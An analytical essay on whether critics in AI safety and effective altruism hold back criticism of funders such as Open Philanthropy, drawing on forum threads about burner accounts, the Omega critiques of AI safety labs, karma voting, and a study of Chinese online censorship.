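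Gooen also sympathised with the leaders. They are outnumbered and short of time, and readers forgive a harsh post about a powerful organisation more easily than a harsh reply from one. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog publicly answered what he called misconceptions about what the organisation's catastrophic-risk team funds and why, but added that he did not expect to have much time for comments. Gooen thought it disastrous for trust that leaders find it hard to answer critics in public but can easily act against them in private.

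Gooen claims that the best-placed critics stay quiet, which is plausible because grantees know things about a funder that outsiders don't. He also thinks that those who do speak usually have less to say. That is doubtful as a general rule, because a former grantee or a rival funder can know a lot and still have little to lose by speaking.

A former funder gave an example of a well-informed, independent critic in an EA Forum comment about Open Philanthropy's dominance. He said that Open Philanthropy welcomed critique better than almost any other philanthropy, but that people still seemed intimidated and some obvious questions never came up. He cited the Regranting Challenge, a programme that by his account gave $70 million to the Gates Foundation, whose endowment was $55 billion. He had not seen anyone ask why such a rich foundation needed the money. The only criticism of the programme he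 had seen came from another funder, who did not depend on Open Philanthropy for future grants.

We would expect this pattern if people posted criticism only when it carried little risk to them, but the evidence is one person's recollection of what he had read, and he said he might have missed something. He also thought his question might have a good answer. The money was for work such as a tuberculosis vaccine, so most people in AI safety had no particular reason to write about it.

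### What the best-known critics had at stake

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, is probably Open Philanthropy's most persistent critic on LessWrong. After the funder announced that it was withdrawing from some areas, he argued in a comment that its longtermist grantees now had to be people who would not embarrass it or say strange or controversial things. He wrote that the funder would never state this requirement, and that people who failed to take the hint would just get less money. He labelled the comment as speculative and later corrected several details.

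Habryka also wrote there that Lightcone could not get Open Philanthropy's money. If so, the comment put no future grant from that source at risk. He still depended on other donors, some of whom may like him to be outspoken. Anything critical he wrote while Open Philanthropy was paying part of Lightcone's costs is better evidence that someone who depends on a funder can speak critically. However, Lightcone's later loss of that support may discourage other grantees from following his example.

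Eliezer Yudkowsky was in a similar position when he attacked the funder's record in December 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected human-level AI too late and put the chance of catastrophe too low, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. He asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with more alarming views had directed substantial money or the funder had promoted such views. Evidence that it had let staff voice other opinions would not change his mind.

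Yudkowsky called himself an outsider who had stopped engaging much with what he took to be a lost cause. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that funding prospects for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, would depend on the beliefs he was attacking. So by his own account, he had little to hope for from the funder. His post was well received, scoring about 50 on the EA Forum. It is also listed under Yudkowsky in a LessWrong audio feed limited to curated posts and posts with at least 125 karma.

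Several of the insiders who answered Yudkowsky described their work precisely enough for colleagues to recognise them. In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone who had done much of the engineering for one of Open Philanthropy's reports said that its basic argument, which pointed to faster progress, was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Another commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. On the EA Forum, a participant in a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed the dates by which eight people there had given human-level AI a 50% chance, with a median of 2034.

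These replies show that people close to the funder will discuss its past beliefs in public, but most of them were defending it, which is safer than attacking it. One commenter said they had found a published report that put the risk at about 5 per cent "silly at the time", and that most of the people making AI risk grants at the funder had held higher estimates. If so, outsiders had a misleading picture of staff opinion, although nothing in the comment suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear.

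A different commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want this known, because they worried that it would draw others into building AI without persuading them of the danger. They withheld their views for fear of harm to the world, a form of self-censorship that a count of dependent critics would not detect.

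David Thorstad, a philosopher whose blog criticises effective altruism, is evidence against the view that only people with nothing to lose speak up. When he described his experience on the EA Forum, he was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. He reported more openness, interest and tolerance from effective altruists than from many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones. He had said the same to a senior academic critic the day before.

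Thorstad cautioned that he couldn't promise he would never face a sanction, that he sometimes had to change how he spoke to get a hearing, and that he did not claim to speak for critics in other positions. An academic philosopher can also look for work at universities that don't care what a foundation thinks of him. Because Thorstad was partly dependent, his evidence deserves more weight than a complete outsider's, but we can infer little from it about someone whose whole salary comes from one grant.

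### Critics with more to lose

Gooen himself spoke out while his organisation needed funding, signing an essay that said funders frightened people, including him. However, he criticised the general situation and did not name a bad decision by any funder. The essay may state all he believed, but it would look much the same if he had left out more specific criticism.

An EA Forum post from March 2025 raises the same difficulty. Its author, who had worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism, argued that organisations defer far too much to funders. One had changed its strategy after about three sentences of feedback, without a conversation. Others had gone ahead with projects that everyone involved thought were a bad idea, because a funder liked them. The author says they left out the names to protect other people's confidentiality, which is a good reason.

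The response to that post was friendly. A grantmaker in animal welfare agreed with much of it and mentioned that a grantee had recently admitted a programme was not working, which the grantmaker found refreshing because it was so rare. Another commenter, who had run an organisation for seven years and got only a minority of its money from effective altruists, could scarcely believe the stories and could hardly imagine deferring to a funder who knew less about the work than the staff did. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if organisations defer more to funders when they depend on them more.

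None of these cases includes a documented penalty for criticising a funder. They show that some people who depend on funders do criticise them, but not how often this happens.

### A fair count

Nobody appears to have counted how many critical posts come from dependent authors, though it would not be especially hard. A researcher could take the 100 highest-scoring posts on each site from 2025 and from 2026 that criticise an AI safety organisation, funder or idea, and add a random sample of lower-scoring critical posts, since well-known authors tend to attract more votes. The researcher would have to define criticism and list the questions that are risky to write about before looking at who wrote the posts.

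Two coders would then independently record how financially dependent each author was on the target on the day of the post. They would need to know whether the target had paid the author or the author's employer in the previous two years, whether an application or renewal was pending, and whether the author had another realistic source of income. A coder who looked only at Habryka's 2022 grants would wrongly count him as dependent in 2025. Authors the coders could not identify, including most people with burner accounts, would need a separate category.

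The result would mean little without the same information about everyone who posts, because dependents' share of critical posts has to be compared with their share of all authors. Suppose dependents wrote 70 of 200 critical posts, or 35 per cent. If they made up 70 per cent of all authors, they would be criticising at less than a quarter of the rate of independents, but if they made up 30 per cent, they would be criticising about a quarter more often.

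The comparison should count authors rather than posts, because a few prolific people can distort the totals. In November 2025, participants in one writing residency produced more than a quarter of all LessWrong posts. The comparison should also leave out people who post only technical results, since they may have no interest in discussing organisations.

Even if clearly few people who depend on a funder criticize it, the reason could be that they agree with it. Comparing what the same authors write about different targets would help to rule out general politeness and lack of time as explanations. Tracking what they write after a grant ends would help to distinguish agreement from fear.

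## Anonymous posts and secret votes

Anonymous posts and secret votes are the obvious places to look for dissent that people would not sign. Someone who hides her name is more likely than most critics to be afraid, and the same may be true of a reader who votes for a criticism without commenting. But a count of dependent critics has to exclude burner accounts, because nobody can tell whom their owners depend on.

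### What anonymity buys

The grantee who hoped for $200,000 in future grants had an expected loss of $6,000 from a signed post. If she posts anonymously, she loses the money only if someone also works out who she is, so posting is worthwhile when

benefit of the anonymous post > chance of being identified × chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

With a 5 per cent chance of being identified, her expected loss falls to $300. Her benefit also falls, because she gets no credit and readers trust her less. In the earlier example, the 800 dependent critics' benefit from a signed post was spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. If anonymity removed four fifths of that benefit, they would divide as follows.

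| Benefit of a signed post | Best choice | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1,500 | Say nothing | 120 |
| $1,500 to $7,125 | Post anonymously | 450 |
| Above $7,125 | Sign | 230 |

Without burner accounts, 320 of the 800 critics would have signed their criticism and 480 would have said nothing. Anonymity therefore brings out most of the criticism that would have gone unsaid, though it also leads 90 people who would have signed to hide their names. Since self-censorship means withholding a view, people on a forum full of burner accounts could be very afraid and still censor themselves fairly little.

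Anonymity protects the best-informed critics least. If an objection rests on a meeting that only three people attended, the chance of being identified might be one in three. The expected loss is then $2,000, which equals the largest benefit anyone in the example could get from an anonymous post, so the 480 go back to saying nothing. *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, an EA Forum post from February 2023, claims that more than twenty anecdotes support one of its complaints, but says they would be published only if the details did not reveal who wrote the post.

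Burner accounts may also fail to hide who is posting. In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, one participant thought AI systems might become much better at recognising people by their writing style within a decade. Another said that burner accounts usually protect people less than they expect, unless they take a step such as having a language model rewrite their text. A third pointed out that anyone with access to the Forum's database could find the email address behind an account.

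### Why people hid their names in early 2023

The burner-account thread began with a post lamenting the accounts, which its author took as a sign that members did not trust one another. The author argued that if the people using them were responding rationally to their surroundings, the surroundings needed fixing. The author also thought that some of the anonymous comments had crossed into "actual cowardice". Another participant skimmed a few days of posts and comments for about five minutes and listed ten recently created anonymous accounts to show how common the practice had become.

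*Why People Use Burner Accounts* is a first-hand report of a chilling effect, written by someone whose employer got significant funding from Open Philanthropy. They feared that asking awkward questions about a grant would put them on a blacklist and lose their employer its funding. They put the chance that Open Philanthropy had a blacklist at between 1 and 20 per cent, and said that even this was too high for someone who had to make a living. They said they had noticed what they saw as conflicts of interest two years earlier but kept quiet for fear of being blacklisted.

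Other parts of the post were less reliable. It claimed that Open Philanthropy had bailed out a conference after the event. The author retracted this when the organiser replied under his own name with the dates on which funders had approved each of the three grants, all before the conference. The error is a reason to give little weight to the author's inferences about how funders behave, though it does not make the author's account of their own fear untrue.

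ConcernedEAs, an anonymous group that published a long essay called *Doing EA Better* in early 2023, made the more general argument that concentrated funding keeps critics silent or anonymous. The argument has four steps:

- People who do the kind of work effective altruists value can seldom get money for it elsewhere.
- A few funders supply most of that money, and Open Philanthropy was close to hegemonic in many areas.
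- The people who run these funders know one another well, so word of a heretical opinion is likely to spread.
- A critic therefore risks losing every funder at once, along with a career and much of a social life.

The group accepted that funders were sincere when they said they welcomed disagreement, but did not think anyone should stake a career on it. In the burner-account thread, it said it would probably stay anonymous until funders sent "costly signals" that it was safe to make deep criticisms, meaning ones that call for significant change. The signal it most wanted was a wider range of views among the people who decide on grants and jobs.

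For AI safety, the funding figures support the first two steps fairly well. The third step is weak, because people who know each other well do not necessarily share blacklists, and the group offered only what it called contextual evidence that they do.

A reader asked for one good deep critique that had not received proper consideration. The group's essay already contained an example, an entry in a criticism contest that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry's author used a pseudonym for fear of career repercussions, and the entry won nothing. The pseudonym let the author publish the warning, but it is unknown whether a signed version would have persuaded more people.

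Another commenter on the ConcernedEAs post had recently published a pseudonymous post urging members not to sleep around within the community. They considered it a deep criticism because it dealt with something intimate and could affect the standing of prominent people. They said that the group's argument did not capture why they had used a pseudonym, and that decentralising the movement would not have made them use their real name. Someone replied that the post was a suggestion about community health, whereas the group had meant proposals such as dropping AI alignment to work on wealth inequality. That may be right, but a count of pseudonymous criticism will still include posts by people who were not thinking about funders.

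People who used or defended anonymous accounts in these discussions gave a wide range of reasons:

| Reason given | Who would impose the cost | Would more funders help? |
|---|---|---|
| My employer could lose its grant | The main funder | Yes |
| A journalist might quote me, and the article would come up in searches for my name | The press and future employers | No |
| I work outside the movement, in a job where reputation matters | My employer or clients | No |
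| My post is favourable, and I don't want to look as if I'm virtue signalling | Other readers | No |
| The subject is intimate | Peers | Probably not |
| The argument could get annoying | Nobody in particular | No |

The table does not show how common each reason was. The last reason comes from a burner account that objected to *Why People Use Burner Accounts* speaking for all such users. The person worried about journalists said they were perfectly happy to express the same opinions at their local group. This person feared outsiders and trusted other effective altruists, which is the reverse of what ConcernedEAs described.

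### The search for a case of retaliation

The sceptics in the burner-account thread blamed an information cascade or the appeal of a respectable excuse, but they did not claim that retaliation never happens. One thought that EA institutions had about as much retaliation as any white-collar workplace. The cases this person knew of had come from power struggles or from giving material support to an institution that others disliked, not from posts on the Forum.

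Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of the safety research group Redwood Research, had argued that people's wish to hide their names was not strong evidence that they needed to. A commenter on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* put this in terms of likelihood. If a forum would have many burner accounts whether or not hiding was necessary, we learn little about the danger from finding many. This seems correct, but the accounts are much better evidence of fear, because few people would give up credit for their work if they saw no disadvantage in signing it.

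Michael Plant, the philosopher who had written about funders hearing only mild dissent, thought Shlegeris had missed the point. He argued that people with power can and do act against their critics, so a promise not to do so means little. Someone replied that GiveWell, the charity evaluator, had liked Plant's own criticism so much that it had started a contest to get more and paid him tens of thousands of dollars. Plant answered that prizes for criticism don't rule out reasonable fears, since the movement had just held a large criticism contest and people were still using burner accounts. Another participant added that Plant's prize had rewarded a technical critique, which is safer than questioning a conflict of interest.

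The closest thing to a case in the thread came from a burner account. Its owner said that an influential senior figure had explicitly refused to support their project because of their opinions. The figure did not say which opinions, but the owner concluded that it must have been their criticism of senior people and organisations, since nobody had ever suggested that their other views were a problem. The owner also said they would have been more comfortable giving a name and details if leaders had responded to such stories by looking for more of them, instead of asking one another and concluding that it never happened. The story may well be true, but nobody could check it, and the owner only inferred its most important part, that their criticism was the reason for the refusal.

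A senior staff member at Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that ignores applicants' Forum history, had heard one rumour of this kind. According to the rejected applicant, an organisation turned them down for not being a longtermist, which it could have known only from their public writing. Even if that is accurate, the organisation objected to the opinion itself rather than to the applicant's publishing it.

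Another participant mentioned PELTIV, a proposal to score people who attended effective altruism conferences. According to an article quoted in the thread, it gave low scores to people who worked on global poverty or climate change and the highest to those who worked for EA organisations or on AI. The proposal was abandoned before anyone used it, and others doubted that it would have marked anyone down for being critical. But someone who has read about it could reasonably wonder what else organisations record about people, so the fear need not have come from a cascade of anonymous posts.

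One signed comment shows how retaliation could happen without any policy. A participant had read a burner account's post as an attack on people like him. He admitted that if he ever learned who wrote it and had to decide whether to hire that person, he would not be able to ignore that feeling, though he knew his reading was uncharitable. He did not work for an EA organisation, so nobody's job depended on his reaction, but people who do make hiring decisions may react the same way.

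How risky a statement feels also depends on who makes it. In the comments on *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, an AI safety worker wrote openly that grantmakers and grantees in Berkeley belonged to one small social circle, which made conflicts of interest almost unavoidable. Another commenter respected this but would have been uncomfortable writing it under their own name. The AI safety worker had never suffered for speaking up but knew others who had. The worker attributed the difference to sharing most of the senior people's ethical beliefs, knowing how to phrase things for the audience, and having achievements nobody could ignore. Even so, the worker shared vaguer criticisms only with people they trusted.

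One participant offered to run an experiment in which he would write a real grant proposal, ask several grantmakers how much they would give him, publish a very harsh criticism of their organisations, and then submit the proposal. Others quickly objected that early estimates might not match the final grant and that the funders could read about the plan on the Forum. The participant suggested finding someone else to run the experiment, whom the grantmakers would not connect with him.

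Even a well-hidden version of the experiment would be poor at detecting a small risk. If funders punished 3 per cent of harsh critics, the experimenter would need 99 such trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, and would still have to tell it apart from ordinary rejections. A 3 per cent risk is large enough to worry a grantee, yet a few dozen anecdotes might easily contain no example of it. So the sceptics are right that nobody in the thread could produce a verified case, but this does not rule out a risk of that size.

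### Omega and the AI safety labs

Most of the burner accounts discussed so far commented on effective altruism in general, but in 2023 an anonymous group called Omega published detailed critiques of two AI safety organisations. Its two main writers were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the EA community. They set out to evaluate organisations that received over $10 million a year and had little outside scrutiny. When a reader asked about their motives, Omega answered that many people were trying to enter technical AI safety while knowing little about the organisations they might join.

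Omega's first subject was Redwood Research, which by the group's count had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the money was for running Constellation, a shared office where many Open Philanthropy staff worked. Omega judged Redwood's research underwhelming for the money, thought it lacked senior machine-learning researchers, and suggested that conflicts of interest had made Open Philanthropy too generous. The group left out some details to protect its sources' confidentiality. It also had an obvious reason to stay anonymous, because the post criticised both a prominent employer and the field's largest funder.

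Redwood, which had read a draft and sent corrections, responded mildly. In the comments, its chief executive, Nate Thomas, thanked the authors and said he shared many of their concerns. He agreed that Redwood produced too little research and attributed much of this to its organisation and management. Readers noticed that he had not answered the points about senior staff and conflicts of interest. The second critique was of Conjecture, a London start-up funded by venture capital. Conjecture also saw a draft, and Omega published the company's response with the post.

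Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, defended it under his own name. He argued that Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad early on. But he also wrote that Open Philanthropy had passed over some academics who were obvious candidates for funding, and that he suspected it of bias against academia. His own lab, which had $1.1 million in funding over three years, was one of the grantees that Omega had compared with Redwood. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that she could have been quicker to approach some of the people he had suggested, and that she expected to end up agreeing with him about many of them.

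This exchange is good evidence that grantees sometimes criticise the main funder in public. Steinhardt named Open Philanthropy, made a specific complaint, and got a courteous, partly apologetic answer. He mentioned that Open Philanthropy already knew his opinion, so he had little to fear from it finding out. He was also a professor whom the funder consulted, and a researcher on her first grant might not have expected the same reception.

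Some readers objected to the anonymity itself. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* appealed to the right to face one's accuser. Its author accepted that anonymity could be useful for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects, but thought it was obviously open to abuse when anonymous authors call an organisation ineffective or suggest that it stop hiring. The danger is real, because readers could not rule out that Omega's authors worked for a rival or had a grudge. A commenter on the Conjecture critique made the milder point to Omega that its authors could not rely on whatever trust they had earned in the field when the evidence was ambiguous.

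Others wanted more critiques like these. A reader whom Omega thanked as "Oli", apparently Oliver Habryka, replied in *Omega's Shortform* that he strongly disagreed with both critiques. But he offered to help with future ones because he thought good critiques were essential to the field, and he said he was sorry the pushback had been stressful. The grant platform Manifund asked Omega for its opinion of another young lab that had applied for money. A later reader was sorry the series had stopped.

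Omega corrected its posts despite being anonymous. On the day the Redwood critique appeared, it removed one claim about Constellation because the incident had happened somewhere else. After readers commented on the second critique, it also revised its recommendation about working at Conjecture.

Omega also collected evidence of self-censorship inside an AI safety office. It reported that about ten people, five of them members of Constellation, felt pressure to conform or defer there, for example in conversations over lunch. They felt they had to behave as they thought funders and senior staff wanted. Omega added this detail after a reader complained that the first version, which mentioned only social pressure "to defer or act a certain way", was too broad to mean anything.

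A woman who worked at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models, replied that she had never felt a need to defer at Constellation. But she described herself as happy to hold her ground and sometimes oblivious to things that bother other people, so she did not think her experience was strong evidence. The ten second-hand reports, chosen by critics of the office and relayed anonymously, are not strong evidence either, though they concern the relevant people, those who ate lunch with their funders.

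### What a vote can tell

Voting is a much safer way to dissent. Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum, including the post's author and any funders, can see a post's score and how many people voted, but not who they were. Site staff with access to the database could in principle look up who voted, and since both operators are involved in grantmaking, that might worry a very cautious voter. For most people, though, the risk is very small.

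A member's vote counts for more as her karma rises, and she can cast a "strong" vote that counts for more than an ordinary one. A score of 60 could therefore come from 60 newcomers or from ten veterans whose strong votes are worth six points each. If a post criticizes a funder, private agreement from ten established researchers would be more striking than agreement from 60 people who joined last month, but the score would be the same. One commenter on the ConcernedEAs post was uncomfortable with a site where one person's opinion counts for more than another's.

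Comments have a second score for agreement, which does not affect the author's karma. A reader can upvote a comment because it is thoughtful and still mark it as wrong. In early 2023, posts had only one score. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* asked readers to vote on its effort, whatever they thought of its conclusions, and called for separate buttons on posts too. A commenter on *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* made the same request. The score of a critical post from that period therefore doesn't show how many of its readers agreed with it.

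One plausible reading of a high score is that it rewards critics and so makes criticism less risky. A participant in *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* argued that effective altruists give status to people who criticise, especially bravely and in public, and even more to people who admit they were wrong. She concluded that signing one's name was usually the better bet, because a critic would gain credit if the post did well and even more if it did badly but turned out to be right. Someone replied that she had left out the case in which powerful people decide the critic is a troublemaker and quietly end the critic's prospects.

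The main weakness of this reading, raised in the reply, is that the people who award karma are mostly not the people who award grants. A post with 300 points may please hundreds of readers and annoy the one person who decides whether to renew the author's grant. Popularity might still give the author some protection, because a funder would look bad if anyone found out it had punished a popular critic.

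On the other reading, a critical post's high score is evidence that people are afraid to dissent under their own names. If many readers share a criticism of their funder but are afraid to express it, they can upvote someone else's post without commenting. The score then measures how much dissent is missing from the signed discussion.

A high score alone is not enough to tell which of these readings is right, but comparing posts might help. Suppose a post attacking a stranger's research programme gets 60 upvotes and 12 signed comments in support, while a post attacking the main funder gets 60 upvotes but only 3 such comments. Some gap between votes and comments is normal because commenting takes much longer than voting. A consistently wider gap for posts about funders would suggest that people are more willing to agree with them in secret than under their own names. It would not be proof,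 since technical posts may give readers more to add. Anonymous comments would be the best place to look, because they have a separate agreement score.

Participants in the burner-account thread disagreed about whether votes reliably identify worthless posts. One said that the community used voting for this purpose and that burner posts had mostly passed the test. Another agreed that readers had not voted the posts down, but thought this showed that the community was bad at telling worthless posts from good ones.

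The EA Forum's own team found that karma favours topics everyone can follow, an effect unrelated to either reading. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who can follow a post vote for it. A technical post that 200 readers understand gets 10 votes, while an equally good post about a funding dispute that 2,000 readers understand gets 100. Criticism of organisations and funders is easy to follow, so it will tend to score well even if readers are no braver about it than about anything else. The person who started the burner-account thread complained that a short note about drama would attract more comments than any careful post about their work.

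A post's score can be a poor measure of agreement, as three later posts that linked to the thread illustrate. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* had 48 points, and a serious essay on the ethics of anonymous posting had 63. An announcement of a meetup called "EA Burner Accounts Anonymous", dated 1 April and apparently a joke, had 135.

Timing affects karma too. When a reader asked about the Redwood critique's low score on LessWrong, Omega suggested that this might be because it had posted the critique there several weeks late. If so, the score was weak evidence of what LessWrong readers thought of Redwood.

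Secret votes can also discourage criticism. ConcernedEAs mentioned a comment that gave several well-supported reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried. Readers voted it down heavily, and the commenter eventually deleted it, without any funder having to intervene. In the burner-account thread, someone whose comment had done badly joked that they had better use a burner account next time.

### Estimating fear from hidden dissent

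The anonymous posts of 2023 are good evidence that some people were afraid. If even one poster was honest about having kept quiet, then the strongest version of the claim, that nobody withholds criticism for fear of the consequences, is false. The motives the posters describe are so ordinary that it would be strange to dismiss them all as liars. The employee who withheld criticism for two years for fear of a funder is especially relevant, but worked for an organisation in the effective altruism movement that may not have been an AI safety organisation.

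The evidence about causes is mixed. Some people feared funders, others feared journalists or employers outside the movement, and one person said they used a burner account mostly to avoid annoying arguments. The posts do not show that funders punish critics, and they cannot show how much of the fear more funders would remove. ConcernedEAs' explanation fits the people who depend on a grant and say they are worried about losing it, but not the person who posted about relationships, who would have kept the pseudonym anyway.

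Anonymous posts are weakest as evidence of how many people are afraid. The ten recent accounts on the participant's list could belong to ten people or fewer, although one of them, ConcernedEAs, described itself as a group. A commenter on *Why People Use Burner Accounts* pointed out that when several burner accounts report the same thing, there could be one independent observation or many. The EA Forum forbids using several accounts to create an illusion of agreement, but another commenter recalled a troll who had done that and had also invented experts.

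Someone in the burner-account thread suggested that a trusted third party could learn who was behind an account, promise not to reveal it, and confirm only agreed facts, such as where the person had worked and which conferences they had attended. A participant volunteered for the job. If an organiser did this for every anonymous critic of an AI safety funder, readers would know how many people wrote the posts and how many of them depended on the funder.

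That would give a reliable minimum, but it would miss anyone whose criticism would immediately identify them to the funder concerned, and anyone who did not trust the third party.

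## Which questions are safe to dispute

The hypothetical field of 1,000 critics relied on an assumption about which questions were risky to dispute and which were tolerated, and fear affected only the risky ones. People who have tried to draw this distinction in real life have reached almost opposite answers.

### A boundary that researchers could measure

Chinese social media is an unusually clear case because researchers could see which posts disappeared. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before human censors reached them, then checked repeatedly whether they were still online. In the three cases the researchers timed, most deletions came within 24 hours.

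In a 2013 study of censorship on Chinese social media, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts chose 85 topics and sorted them by how politically sensitive they expected each to be. They rated the dissident artist Ai Weiwei as high, the one-child policy as medium and a popular online game as low. They gathered about 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Their ratings were a poor guide to which posts would be removed. Censors removed 24 per cent of posts on high-sensitivity topics, 17 per cent on medium ones and 16 per cent on low ones.

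Online discussion comes in bursts, and the researchers found 87 of them. They identified the event behind each burst and sorted the events into five types: those with potential for collective action (such as protests), criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. Two people familiar with Chinese politics applied the sorting rules separately and agreed on 86 of the 87 events. For each burst, the researchers then calculated

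censorship magnitude = % of posts removed during the burst − % removed on the same topic at other times

The average was 27 percentage points for events with potential for collective action, −1 for policy and −4 for other news.

Attacking or praising the state made no measurable difference to a post's chance of being removed. In three cases involving collective action, censors removed about 80 per cent of the critical posts and about 80 per cent of the supportive ones. On three policy topics, they removed about 10 per cent of each. They left up a post calling the government of Yulin City shameless, greedy and inhumane, but removed one that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's record on the grievance behind his attack. One exception was criticism of censorship, which the censors removed at a high rate throughout the six months.

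Anyone who had counted harsh posts about Chinese officials in 2011 would have found plenty, and might have concluded that people could say what they liked. A fair count of criticism in AI safety needs a list, made beforehand, of the questions that are risky to dispute. Specialists in the Chinese case made a careful list of sensitive topics, but it predicted rather little about what would be censored, so a list for AI safety is likely to be partly wrong too.

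The comparison with the forums fails in one important way, because King and colleagues measured the removal of posts that people had already written. They acknowledge that their method misses self-censorship and the threats and violence that may cause it. No censor deletes criticism from LessWrong or the EA Forum, so the question there is whether people censor themselves. There is also no reason to expect the same boundary between safe and unsafe questions. The Chinese government worried about people acting together, whereas a foundation or a company may worry more about its reputation.

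### Two accounts of which criticism hurts

ConcernedEAs, the anonymous group that blamed concentrated funding for keeping critics quiet, said that effective altruists welcome "shallow" critiques and resist "deep" ones. It defined shallow critiques as small technical adjustments in the movement's own vocabulary, and deep critiques as those that suggest something significant has to change, criticise prominent people or their ideas, and may make the author look like an outsider. Apart from the unsuccessful contest entry on cryptocurrency money, the group's evidence was mainly reports from critics. Some said they had learned to present objections as naive questions, because people who contradicted orthodox positions outright were told they had "poor epistemics", meaning bad habits of reasoning.

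In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) had already argued nearly the opposite. He thought effective altruists enjoyed sweeping criticism of their movement but found specific criticism painful. A post arguing against basing development aid on randomised trials had 389 upvotes, the sixth-highest score on the EA Forum at the time, while a careful post by a community leader typically got 25 to 50.

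Alexander's best example came from psychiatry, his own profession. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting had many sessions on racism and bias in psychiatry, and he thought almost any psychiatrist there would have cheerfully agreed that the field was racist. To start an argument, he suggested asking them why they prescribe esketamine rather than ordinary ketamine for treatment-resistant depression. That question sounds minor, but it implies that the psychiatrist being asked has let regulators and drug companies make the decision, to the detriment of patients, and that other psychiatrists may be better doctors.

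Within effective altruism, Alexander compared a post that accused the movement of being too individualistic with a critique of Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform. The critique argued that the programme had done much less good than the funder's other work and that the funder had been slow to end it. Unlike the post about individualism, it reached a conclusion he could not have guessed beforehand, would lower the standing of people he could name, and recommended a specific action to the funder. The replies were polite, but he thought the critique had upset people, because they argued about its fairness, its arithmetic and its hostility to identifiable individuals. A global health researcher who commented on Alexander's essay recognised the pattern, saying that colleagues readily agreed their field was neo-colonial but attacked anyone whose paper showed that a particular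 treatment programme had not worked as well as claimed.

Some simple arithmetic supports Alexander. What a criticism threatens each person with is roughly

expected loss = chance that someone acts on the criticism × what the person would then lose

Suppose one post argues that AI safety researchers should abandon their main approach, and doing so would cost 1,000 people $100,000 each. Another argues that a single programme has failed, and acting on that would cost its five staff the same amount each. If the first post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing anything and the second has a 1 in 10 chance, the expected loss is $10 for each of the thousand and $10,000 for each of the five, so the thousand can applaud the first post at little risk to themselves.

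But if a large donor takes up the sweeping proposal and its chance of success rises to 1 in 10, a thousand people each stand to lose $10,000. That would explain why sweeping criticism is popular until somebody seems likely to act on it. It might also explain why ConcernedEAs, who wanted funders to change how they work and proposed a long list of reforms, met more resistance than Alexander.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, and they make different predictions in only two of the four possible cases. For example, ConcernedEAs counted criticism of prominent figures as deep, and Alexander would call most of it specific.

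| | Little would have to change | A great deal would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular is at fault | Both: safe | ConcernedEAs: costly. Alexander: enjoyed |
| Identifiable people are at fault | ConcernedEAs: safe, unless the people are prominent. Alexander: painful | Both: costly or painful |

Alexander and ConcernedEAs also had different harms in mind. Alexander was describing how readers react, and a heated comment section is not a penalty. Some critics would welcome one. ConcernedEAs was worried about grants and jobs. Karma comes mostly from people who don't award grants, so Alexander's upvote figures do not refute this concern, and the group's reports that critics watch their tone do not show that any critic lost money.

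The criminal justice case shows that a painful criticism can be tolerated. ClaireZabel (2022), in *[Linkpost] Criticism of Criticism of Criticism, ACX*, shared Alexander's essay on the EA Forum and picked out the passages that praised this kind of critique. She worked at Open Philanthropy, though not on the programme concerned. We can't tell from one employee's approval how her colleagues on that programme felt about the critique, or whether any of them would have held it against its author.

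### The objection that the accusation is too easy

Alexander also distrusted the accusation because it follows a familiar pattern. Once someone has said that a group welcomes criticism, he wrote, people expect to hear that it welcomes only the harmless kind and punishes the rest. They would want to believe this whether or not it was true, so they should be especially careful before accepting it. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that people expect this claim because it is almost always right, just as they expect the sun to rise without demanding new evidence each evening. Another defended Alexander's caution, arguing that even if the familiar story is right 19 times out of 20, it is worth stopping to check because people are least careful when repeating one.

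In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, Alexander denied that effective altruists invite sweeping criticism to avoid specific criticism. He thought they sincerely wanted to know if they were doing something wrong. He compared them to a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism, hoping to hear that he sings off-key, and is told that there is no God. The pastor can fairly say he wanted a different kind of criticism, provided he said so beforehand and has at some point thought responsibly about whether God exists. The analogy works less well for a dominant funder, because someone who doubts the funder's basic premise may have nowhere else to apply.

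Remmelt, who wrote the post about individualism, objected that Alexander had mistaken him for someone repeating fashionable opinions. He said that the post drew on dozens of research papers and many rounds of feedback, and that he had felt "quite some tension" about publishing it in the community. So at least one person who made a sweeping criticism was uncomfortable doing so, even if readers enjoyed it.

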